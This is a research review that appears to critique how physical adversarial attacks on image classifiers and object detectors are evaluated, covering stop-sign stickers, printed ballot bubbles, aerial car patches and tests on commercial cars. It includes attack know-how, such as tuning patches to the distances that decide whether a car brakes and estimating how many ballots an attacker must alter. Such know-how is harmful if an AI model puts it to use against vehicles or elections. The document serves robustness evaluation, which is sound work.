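The target label for the stop signs was "speed limit 45" for LISA-CNN and "speed limit 80" for GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN labelled the clean signs correctly in every test, so ordinary errors don't explain its results. Eykholt and colleagues report no test with harmless stickers, but this matters little for a targeted attack because random stickers would be very unlikely to produce "speed limit 45" in 15 photographs out of 15.

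The main weakness is that the researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand. When they cropped the images at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the targeted success rate of the abstract stickers fell from 100 to 70 per cent on LISA-CNN and from 80 to 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label in 90 per cent of cases, and GTSRB-CNN in all of them. Each rate for fixed positions is also based on only 15 photographs, and the researchers didn't control the lighting.

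At the fixed positions, the camera was no more than 40 feet from the altered sign, and beyond 20 feet it faced the sign head-on. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) nevertheless states that the sign can confuse a vehicle "from any distance and viewpoint".

A vehicle has to detect a sign before classifying it, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that these signs did not fool object detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had studied only classifiers, and that an improved version of their method could attack a detector. Later researchers attacked detectors directly, tested far more scenes, and tried to make the changes less noticeable. Ji and colleagues, for example, keep their patch to the edge of the sign so that its numbers and symbols stay visible.

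### Four kinds of test

The road-sign experiments used photographs, which are realistic but slow to collect. Researchers now also use three kinds of partly or wholly simulated test.

| Instrument | Realism | Control | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real captures, as in APRICOT | Real patch, scene and camera | Little control over light or position | Any model can run on the same photographs, but a new patch needs new ones |
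| Patches rendered into real photographs, as in REAP | Real scene, simulated patch | Free choice of patch, fixed viewpoint | High |
| Driving simulators, such as CARLA | Everything is simulated | Free choice of viewpoint, weather and traffic | High |
| Scenes reconstructed from photographs, as in AdvScene | Model of a real place | Free choice of patch and, within limits, viewpoint | High once the reconstruction exists |

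*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) presents 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Each patch was designed to make one of three detectors report an object that wasn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in public places, choosing the distance, angle and setting themselves. The patches were 10 inches across and generally filled about 2 per cent of the picture.

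The researchers counted a success if the detector drew a box with a confidence above 0.30 and an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch. They ignored boxes more than twice the size of the patch, so that detecting a bench under the patch wouldn't count. The table gives success rates for patches tested on the detector they were made for.

| Detector | Target object, digital | Target object, printed | Any object, digital | Any object, printed |
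|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Braunegg and colleagues conclude that fooling detectors in uncontrolled settings is possible but hard. The table overstates how much of the loss printing and photography cause, because the digital patches filled 5 to 25 per cent of the image. Among patches that filled less than 10 per cent, the targeted rate on Faster R-CNN was 7 per cent for digital patches and 15 per cent for printed ones. The rate for any object still fell, from 80 per cent for digital patches to 41 per cent for printed ones. The patches in a digital control have to match those in the physical test in both size and pattern.

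APRICOT has no photographs of harmless patches. Round patches often made detectors report doughnuts or frisbees, and bright colours may explain the many reports of kites. An ordinary bright disc might have caused some of these errors too, so success rates that count any reported object may exaggerate the effect of the adversarial pattern. Targeted rates, which count only reports of the object the attacker chose, are better evidence. *Segment and Complete* (2021) added exact outlines of the patches and more accurate boxes, which should make it easier to decide which detections a patch caused.

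In REAP, Hingun and colleagues digitally added patches to real street photographs containing 14,651 signs. For each sign, a program finds reference points on the outline and calculates how a flat patch would look from that angle. It then adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast to match the sign. To check the rendering, the researchers photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch. This showed how closely the rendered patches resembled the printed ones, but not whether detectors made the same errors on both.

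The next table gives the percentage of signs each detector missed or mislabelled, with the attack gain in brackets. The last two columns are for detectors adversarially trained on patches.

| Patch, in inches | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Trained Faster R-CNN | Trained DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
| 10 × 10 | 15.4 (+11.1) | 33.7 (+15.2) | 32.0 (+17.9) | 3.8 (+0.7) | 1.8 (−7.6) |
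| 10 × 20 | 22.4 (+18.1) | 42.7 (+24.2) | 35.4 (+21.3) | 6.1 (+3.0) | 1.2 (−8.2) |
| Two of 10 × 20 | 50.0 (+45.7) | 72.8 (+54.3) | 62.8 (+48.7) | 13.9 (+10.8) | 3.6 (−5.8) |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less effective than people had believed. That holds for the smallest patch, but the largest made the undefended detectors fail on half or more of the signs. The largest patch is also close in size to those used in the earlier studies with high success rates, so their REAP results contradict those studies less than their conclusion suggests.

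Using one pattern for every sign of the same type may also have weakened the attack. On a simpler version of the benchmark, making a separate patch for each sign raised the success rate against the trained Faster R-CNN from 5.1 to 16.0 per cent. The researchers call the rate for separate patches an upper bound for all threat models, but a better search could exceed it.

The negative gains for the trained DINO mean that it missed fewer signs when they carried a patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to patches during training, and it may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. Testing it with harmless patches would help show whether it did.

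In the REAP benchmark, lighting affected the attack success rate more than geometry did. Leaving out the brightness adjustment raised the rate by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN, so testing a patch pasted in at full brightness overstates the threat. But REAP adds the patch after the camera has processed the picture, so it can't show how a bright sticker would have changed the exposure.

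In a driving simulator, the evaluator can repeat the same approach to a sign in sun and rain, changing nothing else. However, simulated scenes are less realistic, and Hingun and colleagues add that building varied ones takes a lot of work. A simulated street also may not resemble the place where a vehicle will drive.

AdvScene builds a model of a real place by fitting a large set of soft, coloured blobs to photographs taken from many positions. It can then draw the scene from new positions, with the patch attached to the surface of an object in the model. Yuan and Zhang checked the method against photographs of printed patches, but they restrict it to flat patches in mostly static scenes and did not vary weather, shadows or motion blur.

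### The operational envelope

The operational envelope of a physical attack is the set of viewing conditions under which it succeeds. If θ stands for one combination of distance, angle and other conditions, and S(θ) is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, Yuan and Zhang define the envelope as

E = { θ in the tested range : S(θ) = 1 }

Repeated photographs from one position may give different results, so the evaluator has to set a threshold, such as success in at least half of them.

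An average success rate hides the envelope and depends on how often the evaluator sampled each condition:

average ASR = Σ (share of photographs from condition c) × (ASR under condition c)

Suppose a patch always succeeds at 5 metres and never at 20. Ninety photographs from 5 metres and ten from 20 give an average success rate of 90 per cent, and the reverse gives 10 per cent. Changing the mix of distances can produce any other average, even though the patch and the model stay the same.

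The graffiti-like stickers of Eykholt and colleagues succeeded from one of five positions at 5 feet, two of three at 10 feet and all seven positions from 15 to 40 feet. The reported average of 67 per cent gives the 5-foot distance a third of the weight because the researchers photographed the sign from more angles there. Giving each of the seven distances equal weight raises the average to 84 per cent.

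A drive-by test also implicitly gives some distances more weight than others, because a slower car records more frames per foot. If the test uses every tenth frame of a video shot at 30 frames per second, a car at 20 miles per hour supplies one image about every 10 feet, and a car at 5 miles per hour supplies one about every 2.4 feet. Close views therefore dominate the average if the driver brakes for the sign.

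Evaluators should publish a grid of success rates by distance and angle, with the number of trials in each cell. If they also need a single figure, they can weight the cells by how often the system will meet each condition, and state the weights. Quoting only the highest cell would be misleading, because it may be high by chance. If the true rate were 50 per cent everywhere and each of 20 cells held ten independent trials, at least one cell would show 80 per cent or more about two times in three.

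### The worst case when nobody controls the weather

Because an attacker on a road controls the patch but not the weather, "worst case" can mean at least two things. Let F(p, c) be the probability that the model fails with patch p under conditions c:

- worst patch under usual conditions: maxₚ E꜀[ F(p, c) ]
- worst patch under the worst conditions: maxₚ max꜀ F(p, c)

EOT searches for a patch of the first kind, with a high average success rate across conditions. This suits an attacker who puts up a sticker and leaves. Which patch is best depends on the local climate. For example, patch A might succeed 90 per cent of the time in sun and 10 per cent in rain, while patch B succeeds 50 per cent of the time in both. Where it rains a fifth of the time, A averages 74 per cent and is the stronger patch. Where it rains three-fifths of the time, A averages 42 per cent and B is stronger. The second definition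 can show that a dangerous combination of conditions exists, but it ignores how common the conditions are and gives a rare combination the same importance as a daily one.

Attackers control some of the viewing conditions by choosing the site. A patch that works only within 10 metres has a low average success rate over all signs, but an attacker can put it on a sign that a hedge hides until the car is 10 metres away. The evaluator should therefore take the worst case over everything the attacker can choose, including the site and the patch's position on the sign, and average only over the rest.

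## Do digital scores predict physical results?

Physical tests take far more work than digital tests, which anyone who has the image files can repeat exactly. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed 144,000 small images at no more than 96 to a page, which takes at least 1,500 pages.

Digital scores also seem to be conservative estimates of physical robustness. Printing and scanning add noise that the attacker doesn't control, so they should only weaken an attack. Kamal and colleagues call the digital domain the attacker's best case for this reason. If that is right, a model with 70 per cent robust accuracy against digital attacks should have at least 70 per cent against printed ones.

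### When a digital score is a safe bound

This argument has a valid form. Let D be the set of images that a digital attacker may produce from one photograph, and P the set that a camera could record after a permitted change to the real object. If D contains everything in P, a model that labels every image in D correctly also labels every image in P correctly. Averaging over the test set gives

true digital robust accuracy ≤ true physical robust accuracy

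The condition usually fails because a bold sticker changes pixel values by far more than a budget such as 8/255. Raising the budget enough to cover every sticker makes the bound useless, since at 255/255 true robust accuracy is zero for any model that doesn't give every image the same label. Patch certificates come closer to meeting the condition.

The inequality also applies only to true robust accuracy. Suppose the true value is 40 per cent digitally and 50 per cent physically, but the model still classifies 60 per cent of images correctly under a weak digital attack. The measured digital score then overstates physical robustness by ten percentage points, even though printing makes attacks harder.

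Even if printing weakened every attack, evaluators couldn't safely print only the strongest digital attack, because another might lose less of its strength on paper and end up stronger.

### Six attacks on printed ballots

Kamal and colleagues tested this on image classifiers that decide whether the bubble beside a candidate's name is blank or filled. They trained four models themselves and did not attack any system used in American elections. The smallest was a linear classifier (SVM) with 2,001 parameters, and the largest was CaiT, a transformer with 57 million. The convolutional networks ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were in between.

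The researchers ran six gradient attacks on each model, at six budgets, using 1,000 images of bubbles, 500 blank and 500 filled. Three attacks limited the size of the change, measured by the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, and the other three limited the number of altered pixels. They then printed every altered image on a laser printer, scanned the pages and cut out the bubbles.

Six election-security experts looked at printed examples and chose, for each attack, a budget at which the noise was imperceptible. The main results use their most common choices, including 16/255 under ℓ∞, 2 under ℓ2 and 20 under ℓ1. At 16/255, the ℓ∞ attack reduced the robust accuracy of both VGG-16 and ResNet-20 to 0 per cent digitally, but both models labelled every printed bubble correctly. The table gives each model's lowest score under any single attack.

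| Model | Lowest digital score | Strongest digital attack | Lowest score on paper | Strongest printed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% | ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 (tied) | 55.2% | ℓ2 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 (tied) | 70.8% | ℓ1 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% | ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 (tied) | 97.1% | ℓ1 |
| CaiT | 49.8% | ℓ2 | 50.1% | ℓ1 |

Each model's lowest score was at least as high against printed attacks as against digital ones, as the bound argument predicts. But the gap was 0.3 percentage points for CaiT and 97.1 for ResNet-20, so the digital scores ranked the models incorrectly for printed attacks. VGG-16 and ResNet-20 failed completely against digital attacks but were the two most robust models against printed ones. An evaluator who printed only the strongest digital attacks on VGG-16, ℓ∞ and ℓ2, would have measured its robust accuracy at 94.6 per cent and missed the ℓ1 attack that lowered it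 to 70.8 per cent.

The scores near 50 per cent understate how well the attacks worked. Kamal and colleagues note that a model under attack often reads every bubble as filled, including the blank ones. If half the bubbles are blank, robust accuracy is then 50 per cent, even though an attacker who wants to add votes has succeeded every time.

The size of the gap matters for an election. In the paper's model, an attacker compromises a ballot printer and adds noise to candidate A's blank bubble. A voter who leaves the race blank then appears to have chosen A, and a vote for candidate B becomes a double vote, which officials discard. If B has a share p of the ballots and leads by Δ, the attacker must alter a fraction of about

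Δ / (1 + Δ − p)

in a large electorate, ignoring chance variation. For a lead of one percentage point and p = 50 per cent, that is 2 per cent of ballots. The formula assumes that the noise always works. If it works with probability s, the attacker needs to divide the result by s. Against ResNet-20, the printed ℓ1 attack caused 29 errors in 1,000. Even if all 29 were among the 500 blank bubbles, s would be only 5.8 per cent, and the attacker would have to alter about 34 per cent of ballots. The digital score of zero would have suggested 2 per cent.

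ResNet-20 scored high on printed images only when the noise was faint. Under ℓ2, its accuracy fell from 98.9 per cent at a budget of 2 to 51.0 per cent at a budget of 5. The SVM scored 50.0 per cent against the digital ℓ2 attack at a budget of 2, but only 0.1 per cent on printed images at a budget of 15. A digital score is therefore no assurance of robustness to a printed attack with a larger budget.

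### What else changed between file and paper

Kamal and colleagues passed the scans through a denoiser before classifying them, a step the digital test did not include. The denoiser was a network trained on original and scanned images to remove printing noise. It raised accuracy on clean prints from 93.6 to 97.7 per cent for the SVM and from 96.9 to 99.4 per cent for CaiT, with much smaller gains for the other two models. It may also have removed some of the attacker's noise, which would make it a defence.

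The attacks also did not account for the printer or the denoiser. An adaptive attacker would include the denoiser in the gradient calculation and use EOT to average over simulated print and scan errors. ResNet-20's true robust accuracy on printed images could therefore be well below 97.1 per cent. Classifying the digital images with the denoiser and the scans without it would separate the denoiser's effect from the printer's. The paper reports accuracy without the denoiser only for clean prints.

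Some of the errors on paper may not be caused by the attacks. One attack changed at most 20 pixels by a limited amount. At the smallest limit, 4/255, CaiT labelled every digital image correctly but only 90.7 per cent of the printed ones. Its accuracy on paper stayed between 90 and 92 per cent as the limit rose to 64/255. Errors that don't increase with the limit probably came from printing or scanning, so noise from these steps can cause failures as well as prevent them.

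The common budgets also suit some models better than others. No expert chose an ℓ1 budget above 4 for CaiT, but the main results use 20. CaiT's accuracy on printed images was 74.6 per cent at a budget of 4 and 50.1 per cent at 20. It still seems to belong in last place, because the printed ℓ2 attack lowered its accuracy to 50.3 per cent at a budget of 2, and four of the six experts chose at least 2 for this model.

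The ℓ1 attack survived printing better than the ℓ∞ attack on three of the four models, but it is not clear why. Kamal and colleagues compared the attacker's noise before and after printing using three standard similarity measures, and found by all three that the printer reproduced the ℓ∞ noise more faithfully than the ℓ1 noise. One possible explanation is that an ℓ1 budget of 20 lets the attacker turn 20 pixels from white to black, while the ℓ∞ budget limits every pixel to a change of about 6 per cent. Laser printers imitate pale greys with tiny black dots, so printing may lose a faint tint but keep a dark speck. The study didn't test this explanation.

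### Patches on cars seen from above

Attacks of a different kind also ranked differently in physical tests than in digital ones, with no denoiser involved. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. Both were meant to lower a YOLOv3 detector's confidence that the car was there.

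In the digital test, the strips left an average of 14 per cent of this confidence and the roof patch left 27 per cent. In footage from about 40 metres above a street, the printed roof patch left 20 to 34 per cent, close to its digital result, but the printed strips left 43 per cent in one test and 75 per cent in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement relative to the car, which is easy in an image file but hard on a road. A roof patch stays in the same position on the car as it moves.

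This evidence is weaker than the ballot results because it covers one detector and a few cars. The measurements may also not be new, since the caption of the physical results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues. The order of the two attacks changes between the digital and physical tests only if both tests use confidence. By mAP, the roof patch was already slightly stronger in the digital test, where it lowered mAP to 6.0 per cent and the strips lowered it to 7.5 per cent.

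### Pasted patches against photographs

Evaluators often avoid printing a patch by pasting it into a photograph and adjusting its shape to the viewing angle. AdvScene instead attaches the patch to a 3D model of the scene. Yuan and Zhang checked both methods against photographs of real patches on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They had about 305 images per scene.

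For each object, the researchers used a single view to design a patch that would make an image classifier return a chosen label. They then printed the patch and photographed it from many positions. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and produced two digital images from that position, one with a pasted patch and one with AdvScene. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

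| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
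| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 51.72 | 45.96 |

At less than 1 metre and more than 45 degrees, the real patch almost never worked, but the pasted patch succeeded nearly 60 per cent of the time. Yuan and Zhang explain that a pasted patch can keep its frontal appearance, which a real patch loses when the camera sees it from the side. Steep angles can't be the whole explanation, because the real patch succeeded 67 per cent of the time at similar angles from 1 to 3 metres. There were only seven objects, so different ones may dominate different rows.

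The overall averages understate this error. The pasted patch's average success rate is only 6.5 percentage points too high because underestimates in six rows partly offset overestimates in the other two. With each row weighted equally, the typical error is 19 points. The six underestimates are a more serious problem for the bound argument than the large error at close range, because they made the attack look weaker than it was, which a cautious estimate would not do.

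AdvScene's average was within 0.7 points of the photographs' average, which Yuan and Zhang report as 99.30 per cent consistency. Overestimates and underestimates also cancel in that average. The typical error was about 3 points within 3 metres but 16 points beyond, where AdvScene overestimated the attack in both rows. The pasted patch had a smaller typical error at those longer distances, 11 points, but underestimated the attack. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels, so they rely mainly on results at short and medium distances. A car's camera needs to read most road signs from farther than 3 metres, so AdvScene's best results don't cover the distances that matter most for driving.

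### What the printer and camera change

A patch can fail when printed even if the camera doesn't move. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, designed patches for five objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They used two existing attacks at their default settings, one for each of two detectors, and kept the same camera 0.5 metres from the objects. The table gives the detectors' average confidence in detecting the objects.

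| Attack and detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch on YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Robust DPatch on Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The digital patches lowered average confidence by 0.31 and the printed ones by 0.07, less than a quarter as much. Both detectors' confidence in the potted plant was slightly higher with the printed patches than with no patch.

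Biton and colleagues identify colour changes and camera noise as two causes of the gap between digital and physical results. They used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, yet 99 per cent of pixels in photographs of the printed patches differed from the digital versions. To measure camera noise, they photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds under controlled light. On average, 78 per cent of pixels differed between consecutive photographs, and the largest pixel change in each pair averaged 75 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

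These counts show that the pixels changed, but not that the changes made the patches fail. A difference of one step counts the same as a difference of 50, and detectors cope with camera noise in ordinary photographs. The attacks were also weak to begin with. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, only two of the ten digital patches and none of the printed ones would have hidden their object. A stronger attack, or one that allowed for the printer's colours, might have kept more of its effect.

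The researchers then searched for a patch in a physical setup. A projector shines a pattern onto the object, a camera photographs it, and a program adjusts the pattern according to the detector's response. The cycle repeats, so the search accounts for real colours, light and camera noise. In one example, Faster R-CNN detected a cup with a confidence of 1.0. A digital patch lowered this to 0.4, but a printed copy of the patch left it at 1.0. A pattern developed with the projector made the detector miss the cup.

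This suggests a printed patch can fail because its designer searched for it under the wrong conditions, rather than because the detector is robust. The comparison isn't exact, since a projector adds light while a sticker uses ink. The method needs a clear line of sight, a stationary object and a suitable surface, and it worked better on light surfaces. But an attacker who has a printer and the same camera could also test patches and keep the ones that work.

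### Evidence that digital results carry over

The best evidence in favour of digital testing comes from tests of defences. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences, most of which try to find a patch and remove it before the detector detects people. The digital dataset has 94 patches and 94,000 images. Averaged over 11 detectors, average precision for detecting people was 30.7 per cent without a defence. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to between 75.9 and 76.5 per cent, and the least effective raised it to 56.2 per cent.

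The researchers then printed 30 of the patches and took 540 pictures with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and from a wide range of angles. Defences that did well digitally generally did well in these pictures too. The exception was PAD, which still found and removed the patches but often mistook people for patches and removed them as well. As a result, several defences with lower digital scores did better than PAD in the pictures.

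Two things help explain why these results carried over better than the ballot scores. Both tests used bold patches on people, so the type of attack stayed the same. The digital scores also differed by as much as 20 points, so moderate errors wouldn't change which methods did well. But the scores couldn't have separated the top three, which were within 0.6 points of each other. Testing clean photographs from the phone might have revealed PAD's problem before anyone printed a patch.

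The researchers use charts to show that the digital and physical rankings agree, but give no measure of how closely they match. They took 18 pictures per patch, too few to test every patch in every combination of distance, light and angle. The physical test also used patches that were not designed to get past the defences. In a separate test, adaptive attacks got past several defences, while PAD stayed relatively robust.

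Two papers from 2026 report that individual patches still work when printed. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had volunteers wear a printed patch, 24 centimetres square, designed to hide them from a detector. The researchers ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles. They report high success rates, which were highest at 1 to 1.5 metres and from straight ahead.

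This is evidence that a digital patch can still work after it is printed, since the detector found the same people without the patch. But the greatest distance was 1.5 metres and the greatest angle was 30 degrees. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 1.5 metres in about a tenth of a second. The result may matter for a camera at a doorway, but it doesn't show whether the patch would stop a driver-assistance system from detecting a pedestrian in time to brake.

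*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader claim on weaker evidence. Its digital test usefully includes plain and random patches as controls. On one dataset, detectors had an average mAP of 50 to 56 per cent with these patches and 28 per cent with the adversarial patch, so the pattern itself had a large effect. The paper describes success rates for printed patches as consistently high, but it shows example pictures and gives no rates. Bagley and colleagues describe this as a common weakness of patch research, in which physical tests are usually limited and qualitative.

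### Choosing a digital test

Digital results can differ from each other as well as from physical results. Hingun and colleagues compared their road-sign benchmark, which uses real street photographs, with a common shortcut in earlier work, designing an attack on a single synthetic image of a sign. Success rates on the synthetic image didn't predict those on the street photographs. An evaluator who can't print anything should at least use real scenes and match the patch's perspective and lighting to them.

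Tests in a reconstructed scene checked against photographs have the best support so far as predictors of physical results, but only at distances where the scene and photographs agree. For AdvScene, they agree within 3 metres, for one classifier and seven objects. Pasted patches are a rougher guide because they can overestimate or underestimate the physical effect. Small-norm scores are the poorest guide to the effect of a sticker, and the ballot results show that they can misrank models even when the physical attacker uses the same norms.

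The simulated attacker also has to prepare for the conditions in the test. Yuan and Zhang used AdvScene to compare patches made with different kinds of EOT across 59 scenes. Patches made without EOT almost never worked from any view except the one used to design them. Training on changes in angle, size and position greatly widened the operational envelope, while training only on blur, noise and compression barely helped. A digital test that uses a patch made without geometric changes could therefore make a vulnerable model look safe from most positions.

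They also found that penalising unprintable colours made little difference. That result is weak evidence about real stickers, because the patches existed only in rendered scenes and were never printed. Biton and colleagues' experiment included real ink but kept the camera in one place. A digital test needs to simulate both colour errors and changes of view to predict what happens to a sticker on a road.

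Digital tests are most useful for deciding what to print. An evaluator can try hundreds of patches on a computer, then print the strongest few of each type, since the type that does best digitally may not do best when printed. The digital images should go through the same denoising, cropping and resizing as the camera's pictures, so that both tests measure the same system. Where the two tests agree, the evaluator can use the digital one to estimate results for conditions between those photographed. Using it for longer distances than those photographed is riskier, because a method that is accurate at 2 metres may be badly wrong at 20.

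## From misread frames to failures of the whole system

A patch that still works after printing may not change what the machine does. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign and its detector misses the sign in 70 of 100 frames. The per-frame ASR is 70 per cent, but the car will still stop if the other 30 frames come early enough. The system-level success rate is the share of runs in which the machine fails, for example by crossing the stop line. Depending on which frames are missed, a car with a per-frame ASR of 70 per cent could stop in every run or in none.

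### The frames that decide whether a car stops

A car travelling at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of

v² / (2a)

to stop. With hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres from 25 miles per hour (mph), 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. If the detector first finds the sign closer than this, the car can't stop in time, so hiding the sign over the last few metres gains the attacker almost nothing. Hiding it at a great distance gains little either, because the detector often misses a clean sign there. The attack has to succeed between these two distances.

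An attack also has to get past the tracker, the software that links detections in successive frames into one object. A tracker registers an object after several detections in a row and drops it after a run of misses. Baidu's Apollo driving software uses four detections and six misses. If an attack hid the sign in 70 per cent of frames, with each frame independent of the others, the chance that any given six frames were all misses would be 12 per cent. Another published setting requires 40 misses in a row, and the chance that any given 40 frames were all misses would be less than one in a million.

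### Stop signs in a simulated street

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, made the first measurement of what existing stop-sign attacks do to a whole driving system. They tested RP₂, the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, and two later attacks called SIB and FTE, in five combinations with four detectors. The car was simulated, but the detection rates came from real signs:

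1. They printed each altered sign at full size and placed it at the roadside.
2. They filmed it with a phone from 45 metres down to 4, in nine distance ranges, and ran the detector on at least 400 frames from each range.
3. In the simulator, they took the true position of the stop sign and deleted each detection at random, with the probability they had measured for that distance.
4. Ordinary tracking, planning and control software drove the car using the detections that remained.

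The rates therefore include the effects of the printer, daylight and camera on the pattern. The per-frame ASRs for the five combinations were 71.2, 53.3, 53.1, 41.0 and 5.2 per cent, but none of the combinations made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs at each speed.

The highest of these figures, for RP₂ on the detector YOLOv2, is less impressive when compared with the results for a clean sign. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

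| Distance in metres | 4–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | Each range from 25 to 45 | Average of nine ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 0 | 0 | 28.7 | 68.7 | 100 | 100 | 66.4 |
| Sign with RP₂ | 41.8 | 10.0 | 23.8 | 65.4 | 99.9 | 100 | 71.2 |

The attack gain is less than five percentage points. Most of the frames counted as successes are distant ones in which YOLOv2 would have missed any stop sign, and between 10 and 20 metres it found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The paper's later comparisons include only speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign. For YOLOv2, 25 mph was the only such speed.

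SIB on YOLOv3 shows the effect of braking distance more clearly. At 30 mph, the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the line. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to brake.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole system. Earlier attacks had used EOT with the sign's size in the image drawn uniformly from a range. But a sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, and a car at constant speed covers the same distance between consecutive frames. Small sizes are therefore more common, with probability proportional to 1/s². For example, a sign is 30 to 60 pixels wide in twice as many frames as it is 60 to 120 pixels wide. The redesigned attacks draw sizes from this distribution, and only for distances between the braking point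 and the farthest point at which the detector finds a clean sign.

Together, the two changes raised the violation rate from zero to between 10 and 100 per cent of runs, depending on the detector and speed, with an average increase of about 70 percentage points. For RP₂ at 25 mph, changing only the size distribution raised the per-frame ASR from 71.2 to 74.2 per cent, while violations rose from zero to 90 per cent of runs. Within the distances that mattered, the ASR rose from 33.1 to 54.7 per cent, an increase that barely showed in the overall average.

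The original finding of no violations also depends on the car. With hard braking at 35 mph, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused none under any of three tracker settings. With gentler braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another driving package. Gentler braking moves the critical frames farther from the sign, where this attack did better. It also matters what the attacker hides. An existing adversarial T-shirt led to collisions with the pedestrian wearing it in about 47 per cent of simulated runs, and the redesigned version raised this to 82 per cent. (The results table has no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so the attack gain is unknown.)

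Deleting detections at random is a weakness of the method. At 25 mph and 20 frames per second, a car crosses a five-metre range in about nine frames. If the detector misses the sign in half of all frames and the misses are independent, six misses in a row will occur on only 4 per cent of passes. If glare or the angle of the print instead hides the sign for all nine frames on half the passes, six misses in a row will occur on 50 per cent of them. Both cases have the same per-frame ASR, but the simulator can produce only the first, so it may understate how often a real tracker would lose the sign.

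### Four commercial cars

The same research group later tested cars that people can buy. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models from leading brands. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

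The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they reproduced RP₂, SIB and FTE, designed each attack on two public detectors, and tested whether the patterns would transfer to the cars. For each of the 30 combinations of attack, detector and function, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in bright afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the dashboard didn't show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit just after the car passed it. The speed limit check came later because these cars display a new limit only once it applies.

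All the cars displayed clean signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run and two worked in all three runs, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred between academic models.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10, in every run |
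| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10, in every run |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The academic figures overstated some attacks and understated others. FTE had the highest published success rate but never worked, although its developers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car. RP₂ had the lowest, but one version of it hid the stop sign from one car every time. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, the one that recognises both types of sign. The average of 6.67 per cent therefore describes none of the cars. Two patterns worked against that car on every attempt, while the other three cars resisted everything, but in only three runs each, which is too few to rule out a high success rate.

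The two averages also measure different things, since the original papers counted frames and the car tests counted runs. A missing symbol on the dashboard shows that the sign-recognition system failed, but not what the car or driver would have done next. The driver may notice the sign anyway and avoid an accident.

### When the car remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues investigated why so few attacks worked and found that some of the cars store a sign's type and location. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and removed the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted on the missing sign in every trial. An ordinary tracker deletes a missing object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

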